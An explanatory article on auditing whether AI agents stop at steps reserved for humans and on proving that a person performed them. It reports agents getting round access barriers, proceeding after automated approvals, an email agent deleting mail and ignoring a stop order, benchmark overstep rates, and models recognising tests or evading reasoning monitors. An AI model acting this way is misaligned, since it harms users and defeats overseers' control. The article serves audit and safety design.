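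OpenAI chose difficult tasks, so agents probably go wrong less often in everyday use. More importantly, the table counts only bad outcomes. An agent that asked before every click would have a perfect score, but its user would soon approve requests without reading them. Judging how well the policy works would also require knowing how often each model asked unnecessarily.

A second test examined how the models responded to a barrier, such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. The right response was to respect it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI designed the test after training Astra, so the test couldn't have been part of that training. The barriers were mostly low-stakes, and the models' usual safeguards were off.

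Astra did better when the barrier came with instructions. In another test, a second model blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. If an error message reads only "access denied", the agent has to infer that it shouldn't try other ways of doing the same thing. Developers could therefore improve a barrier at a reserved step by adding a message that states who must perform the step and tells the agent to wait.

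An agent that asks for permission must also learn to wait for the user's approval instead of treating any reply as a yes. In a test reported in OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges. Astra often asked the user's permission for certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some cases, its written reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, so it might behave differently with a real user.

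### Testing the hand-back itself

These tests measure whether an agent asks and whether it holds back. OpenAI's policy tests don't show whether Astra would leave the final step of a password change to the user, as the company's developer guide requires. The barrier test comes a little closer to measuring this kind of handoff, because the guide also reserves browser safety warnings for the user. But an agent passes it by stopping at the barrier, whether or not anybody then performs the step.

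*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional software, comes closest to a test of hand-back. In one arrangement, an agent that is uncertain or needs information can ask a human expert to perform a specific action in the software, then continue from the result. In another, an expert watches and takes over if they see a critical error, a serious departure from the task or a potentially irreversible action. In both, control passes to the human and back to the agent. However, the agent asks because it needs help. An expert agent might never ask, which would be a good result in this benchmark even though the agent should still stop at a step reserved for a human.

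A more direct test would use steps that the agent can easily perform correctly. Suppose researchers gave it 100 account tasks, 50 of which included a password change. They could count how many of the 50 password forms it left for the user, and how many ordinary steps it handed back across all 100 tasks. The second count is needed because an agent that stopped at every step would do well on the first. The simulated user should sometimes type a password, sometimes refuse and sometimes not answer. If the agent waits an hour for an answer and then submits a password of its own, researchers should count that as a failure to hand back the step.

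### Summer Yue's inbox

An agent can follow a written rule only while it still has the rule. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account. According to SmarterArticles, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but this time the agent started deleting her mail. She told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

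The likely cause is compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task grows too long, the system replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Yue's inbox was much larger than the test one, and her rule seems to have been left out of the summary. When she later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply isn't good evidence against the explanation, because her question had just added the rule back to the text the model was reading.

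*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows the same failure in an almost identical example. A summary leaves out the user's requirement for approval and describes the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. The user tells the agent to continue, and it deletes ten emails without asking. The paper introduces ConPACT, a set of 750 test cases for measuring how often this happens. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries in these tests kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

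*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a slower loss in long tasks where agents started with three rules. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agents kept track of the goal and their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. After compaction, an agent can therefore keep working toward its goal without the rules for where to stop.

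Permissions can lose their limits in a similar way. Some agents condense past conversations into a long-term memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes "authority collapse", in which the memory keeps a statement but drops the restrictions on its use. For example, "You may pay this plumber's June invoice" might become "The user allows payments to the plumber". This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of models and memory systems. Labeling each memory with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

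Developers can also protect the user's rules from compaction by extracting them and storing them apart from the summary, which preserved most of them in the ConPACT tests. Or they can save space by replacing old screen contents with placeholders while leaving the user's messages alone. On a set of coding tasks, agents using placeholders solved as many problems as agents using summaries, at lower cost.

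Training can teach a model general rules, such as stopping before any deletion, so that it doesn't need a reminder in the conversation. But general training could not have taught the agent that Yue also wanted to approve what it archived, because most users would leave that to the agent. Yue had to tell the agent her rule, and the agent had to remember it throughout a long task.

The most reliable protection would have been an email connection that couldn't delete anything. The agent could have read the inbox and listed its suggestions, and a separate program could have deleted the messages that Yue ticked. Even if the agent had forgotten her rule, the worst it could have done to her mail was suggest deleting the wrong messages. A password form that only the user can submit gives the same protection.

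## Auditing who performed the step

When someone changes a password, the website usually records the time and the session the change came from. If an agent and its user share that session, the entry looks the same whichever of them typed the new password. A company that reserves this step for its employees therefore needs other records to find out whether they really perform it. An audit has to answer four questions:

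| Question | Measure | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent stop at every reserved step? | Missed stops: the share of reserved steps that the agent performed itself | A list of reserved steps from a source other than the agent, and a log of every action |
| Did it stop needlessly? | Needless stops: the share of ordinary steps that it handed back | The same log, with a reason for each stop |
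| Did a person perform the step? | Proven human acts: the share of handed-back steps with proof that a person acted | Proof that belongs to that particular step |
| Did that person exercise judgment? | Catch rate: the share of faulty steps that she refused or corrected | What she saw and changed, and which steps were faulty |

Suppose an agent does account work for a company's employees. In one month it reaches the last step of a password change 200 times and also reaches 11,800 ordinary steps. It stops at 196 of the password forms and hands back 240 of the ordinary steps. Of the 196 forms, 190 come with a signature from the employee's security key. The company also plants an error, such as the wrong account name, in 20 of the forms, and employees catch 13 of them.

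The agent failed to stop at 2% of the steps where it should have, and employees demonstrably performed 97% of the steps it handed them. It stopped needlessly at only 2% of ordinary steps, but ordinary steps are so common that this accounted for 240 of its 436 stops. Needless requests add to approval fatigue, so the company should also track what share of the stops were necessary.

Missed stops are the hardest to count because there is no hand-back when an agent oversteps. The company can find them by comparing the website's list of password changes with the agent's hand-backs. Any change that was made during the agent's sessions but has no matching hand-back needs an explanation.

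Planting errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, is the most direct test of judgment, provided the company cancels the faulty forms before they take effect. The test requires many planted errors, because if employees catch 13 out of 20, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The time an employee spends on a form is weaker evidence, since she can leave it open without reading it.

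### Rules and limits

An agent may leave payments to a human because it was instructed to or because its account has no permission to pay, and these two cases need very different audits.

| | Rule the agent is trusted to follow | Limit the agent can't cross |
|---|---|---|
| How to check it | Watch the agent reach the step many times | Read the list of permissions and try the step with the agent's credentials |
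| What can undo it | A new model, a long conversation or a misleading web page | A change in permissions, or another route to the same result |

Trying to exceed a limit a few times is informative when a permission check enforces it, because the check is ordinary software that gives the same answer to the same request. A language model told to observe the limit might stop before each of 99 payments and still make the hundredth, so a few attempts would reveal less.

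An auditor checking a limit has to look for ways around it, such as a reset link in the user's inbox or access to a terminal. Once the auditor has ruled these out, there should be no cases where the agent failed to stop when it should have. But the auditor can't tell from the limit whether the agent stops needlessly, or who performs the step after it stops.

### What proves a person acted

A click is very weak evidence that a human performed a step, since an agent that controls the browser can click too. The same is true of a typed answer, such as the emailed Yes or No in Microsoft's preview of human supervision. If an agent can open the reviewer's mailbox and answer for her, a "Yes" doesn't show that a person saw the request.

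A hardware key is better. This small device signs a website's request only when someone touches it, and a program on a distant computer can't touch it. With a biometric check, the user's phone or laptop compares a fingerprint or face with a stored one before it signs.

Either kind of proof has to be tied to the specific step. If an employee touches her security key to sign in at 9:00 and the password changes at 9:20, her touch doesn't show who changed it. The website would have to ask for another touch immediately before accepting the new password.

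For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the proof to the details. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. When the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the process roughly like this:

1. The merchant gives the shopping agent a signed checkout with the details of the purchase.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the payment. It passes both to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model.
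3. The user sees the final checkout on that screen and signs.
4. The provider of her payment details verifies the payment mandate and releases a credential for the purchase.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate against the checkout it created, and completes the sale.
6. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment.

A cryptographic fingerprint links the mandates to that checkout, so a hijacked agent can't use the signature for a different purchase. Dynamic linking in European payment law provides similar protection.

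If the user will be away, she signs a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. PayPal's examples of constraints are a budget, product categories and timing. An auditor can tell from the signatures whether a person approved the purchase itself or only the limits on it, so the protocol provides strong evidence of approval or pre-approval. In both cases the protocol reserves only the signing for the user, and the agent carries out the purchase.

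The protocol also has some gaps. One company may play several or all of the roles, so the company that runs the shopping agent could also run the trusted surface. Those who check a signature may rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, and then the proof is only as reliable as the provider. The specification leaves others to decide how long to keep the mandates. According to AP2, work on a standard will continue in groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication.

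| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Click or typed "Yes" | Someone or something with access answered | That a person did |
| Touch on a hardware key | Someone holding the key touched it | Who it was, and whether they knew what it was for |
| Biometric check | The device accepted a finger or face | That the person read what she was confirming |
| Mandate signed with the user present | A key accepted as hers signed this exact checkout | That she understood it |
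| Mandate signed in advance | She set limits, and the agent chose a purchase within them | That she would have wanted this purchase |

AP2 says the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but they are better evidence of what was on the screen than of what the user noticed. If an agent's message reads "Touch your key to continue", many people will touch it, and the signature will be valid. So even with valid signatures, a company that wants to know whether its employees exercise judgment has to plant errors.

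### A recorder in the car

Cars already have a working version of such an audit. UN Regulation 157, the rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations. The text from UNECE, the UN commission that administers it, requires a recorder in every car with such a system. The entries for a drive might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Reason | Who drives next |
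|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Activation | | Car |
| 14:31:45 | Transition demand (the car asks the driver to take over) | Planned event | Car |
| 14:31:52 | Deactivation | Driver turned the wheel | Driver |

This driver took control seven seconds after the request. If the log instead showed that the car began its emergency stopping procedure, an investigator would know that the driver hadn't taken over in time. The recorder must also log collisions, severe failures and any moment when the car suppresses the driver's input. The software version at the time of each entry must be identifiable.

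Timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and a car at 130 km/h covers 36 meters in that time. But when several entries share a timestamp, the record has to preserve their order, so that it shows whether the driver took over before or after a collision.

Two other requirements would suit software agents well. The record needs protection against tampering, including deletion, and the driver can't activate the automated system unless the recorder is working. A company could apply the second requirement by blocking an agent from payment pages while the agent's log is down.

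The log is much better evidence of who was in control than of the driver's judgment. During a transition, the driver can take over by holding the wheel while the car confirms that she is attentive, for example by checking that she is looking at the road or the mirrors. But the regulation doesn't require the log to include where she was looking. This fits the recorder's purpose. GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes documents from the UN's vehicle meetings, reports that the working party accepted that the data could help settle liability but didn't consider this the main goal.

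The global rules for automated driving that a UN forum approved in June 2026 also require a recorder (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposed correction that would require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Images could help an investigator judge whether a driver had a realistic chance to respond, which a list of times can't show.

### Logs under the AI Act

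The EU's AI Act requires much less detail. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the article doesn't specify which events to record.

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Events | A fixed list, with times and reasons | Events relevant to risks and monitoring |
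| Who was in control | Follows from the entries | No general requirement to record it |
| Who checked the result | Not recorded | Recorded for remote biometric identification |
| How long the data last | Until newer entries overwrite them | At least six months |
| In force | Since January 2021 | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

Only systems that identify people remotely must record which people verified a match. A company's log for another high-risk system might contain the entry "application rejected, 10:42" without showing whether an employee or an agent rejected it. A careful provider could record who did, since that would help with monitoring, but the article doesn't mention it.

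The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The systems' providers have to do the same, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

Companies that use these systems must also assign oversight to competent people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organization chart as proof. It recommends naming the reviewer, stating what she may decide and when she should intervene, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A company that reserves steps for people could add fields for who performed each step and the proof.

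### Testing the stops

A company needs to test whether its agent stops before a real accident shows that it doesn't. Early tests were narrow. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, including all the financial transactions in the test. This rate doesn't measure how often the agent asked unnecessarily.

Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill built AuthorizationBench for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs on its 286 tasks. Each task comes with a "contract" that states the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and what counts as overstepping. The software doesn't block the forbidden action, so the benchmark tests whether agents follow a rule when nothing enforces it.

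Programs check changes to files by comparing the result with the starting state. A language model judges the complete record of each run. A person who checked 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts reached the same conclusion about overstepping in 97 of them.

The rate varied from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. Several other results matter for anyone designing an audit:

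- In matched tasks, agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the material contained hostile instructions (17.6%). An audit that only simulates attacks would miss much of the problem.
- More than a third of the oversteps (36.6%) came from tasks where overstepping caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. An audit that only looks for damage would miss those.
- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest.

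The last result doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because a cautious run may include both more questions and fewer oversteps. The simulated user also answered whenever the agent asked and refused any forbidden action it proposed, whereas a real user may be asleep or say yes without reading. Zhang and colleagues didn't grade whether the questions were necessary, so the benchmark doesn't measure needless stops.

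The 19.2% includes only the oversteps that the researchers listed in advance, so the true rate on these tasks may be higher. The tasks were also short, with a limit of five minutes.

### OpenAI's tests of dots

Longer work gives an agent more chances to lose track of its limits. OpenAI tested this in September 2026 on dots, its always-on agents. In one test, it changed the scope of a task or the agent's permissions partway through, for instance by revoking permission for something the agent was about to do. The agents responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which permission changed explicitly. OpenAI says the intended limits were somewhat ambiguous in the other four.

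A second test put a series of related tasks between an initial task and a final one. What the agent was allowed to do often changed from one task to the next without the user saying so, and the agent had to infer this from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the samples for going beyond the intended scope when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the flagged samples involved a severe breach. Typically, the agent carried information from one task into an unrelated one or edited a shared document.

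Some increase is inevitable, because more tasks give the agent more opportunities to go wrong. But if each task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would have raised the rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. The actual rise was larger, which suggests that the agent keeps to its limits less reliably as tasks accumulate, though chance may explain part of the difference. Giving the agent an explicit budget for reasoning improved the results with twelve tasks.

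OpenAI also tested the automated reviewer that checks some of the agents' actions. It had GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, edit records of OpenAI employees' dots so that an action became forbidden. For example, the model might delete the part of a message in which the user gave permission. Each of six categories, such as financial commitments and destructive actions, had 30 edited transcripts. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action.

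This method makes it clear which transcripts should fail. But a model wrote the mistakes in the edited transcripts, and agents may make different ones. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests and measured how many the reviewer refused, to see how often it would interrupt normal work. That rate is only a rough guide to needless stops, since some refusals may have been correct.

### How many clean trials are enough?

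Seventeen passes out of 17 sounds reassuring. The 3/*n* rule for clean runs is a little rough for so few trials, but the exact limit is easy to calculate. If an agent fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit at 95% confidence is the *p* that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 17 trials, *p* is about 16%. An agent that ignored one permission change in seven would still have a 7% chance of passing all 17.

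| Clean trials | Failure rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16.2% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700. In the full set of 49 episodes, four were flagged, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

The trials also have to be independent, so a large count can mislead. In another of OpenAI's tests, dots received 16,600 hostile emails across 100 sessions, and none succeeded. An agent that handles one attack well will probably handle similar ones in the same session well. Counting each email as a trial would rule out a success rate above 0.02%, while counting each session as one would only rule out a rate above 3%. The evidence supports an upper limit somewhere between the two.

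When oversteps are very rare, the judge's errors become a serious problem. If an agent oversteps in 0.1% of 3,000 runs, there are three oversteps. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of the clean runs adds about 30 false alarms. A person can check every flagged run, but she won't see an overstep that the judge missed.

### Agents that recognize tests

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, which is doubtful if the agent can tell them apart. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's earlier models. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model before it identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%).

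Suppose an agent always stops at password forms when it recognizes a test, but submits 5% of them when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the auditor will measure a missed-stop rate of 1%, while the rate in real use will be 5%, assuming the agent never mistakes real use for a test. At the same recognition rate, if 3,000 trials produced no missed stops, only about 600 of them would be evidence about real use, and 600 trials can rule out only a rate above 0.5%.

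An agent can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. But the auditor usually can't tell whether its behavior changed, and Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding such changes. A few days after publishing its report on Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning to it that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

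More realistic tests help, but real work provides the best evidence. A company can draw a random sample of its agent's actual sessions and look for steps reserved for a human that the agent didn't hand back. It should judge the sessions more by what the agent did than by the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and could sometimes evade monitoring when researchers told it to try. It almost never succeeded when a sensitive monitor had the complete record of its reasoning and actions.

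A limit, such as a bank refusing payments from the agent's account, holds whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested.

### Who should audit

*Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), divides oversight into auditing models, monitoring their use and investigating incidents. No single organization is well placed to do all three for reserved steps.

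| Possible auditor | What it knows | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | The model and its test results | It sells the agent |
| The company using the agent | Its own rules, logs and staff | It may prefer to blame an employee |
| The website or bank | Which changes took effect | It doesn't know which steps the company reserved |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the others provide | It depends on their cooperation |

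An outside auditor should choose which sessions to examine and which errors to plant, because the developer and the company both have reasons to want a good result. Records from the website or bank are valuable because neither the agent nor its developer wrote them.

In Microsoft's preview, only the person who made the tool can open its detailed logs, and that person may also be the one who answers the agent's requests. An auditor would then need help from the person whose judgment she is examining.

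Car regulation handles this better because Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the recorder to a separate testing body before the car gets approval. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* also asks for details of how to download the data and how long the recorder keeps them. Software agents could have a similar arrangement, with a standard log that an auditor can read without the developer's help. The log should show who submitted a password form but leave out the password.

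Even with good access, a single company may never have enough cases. An agent that encounters 200 password forms a month would take 15 months to reach 3,000. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model, and a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted most of the logs it needed. Companies that use the same agent could pool their results. Or a company could remove the agent's ability to submit the form, which an auditor might be able to check in an afternoon.
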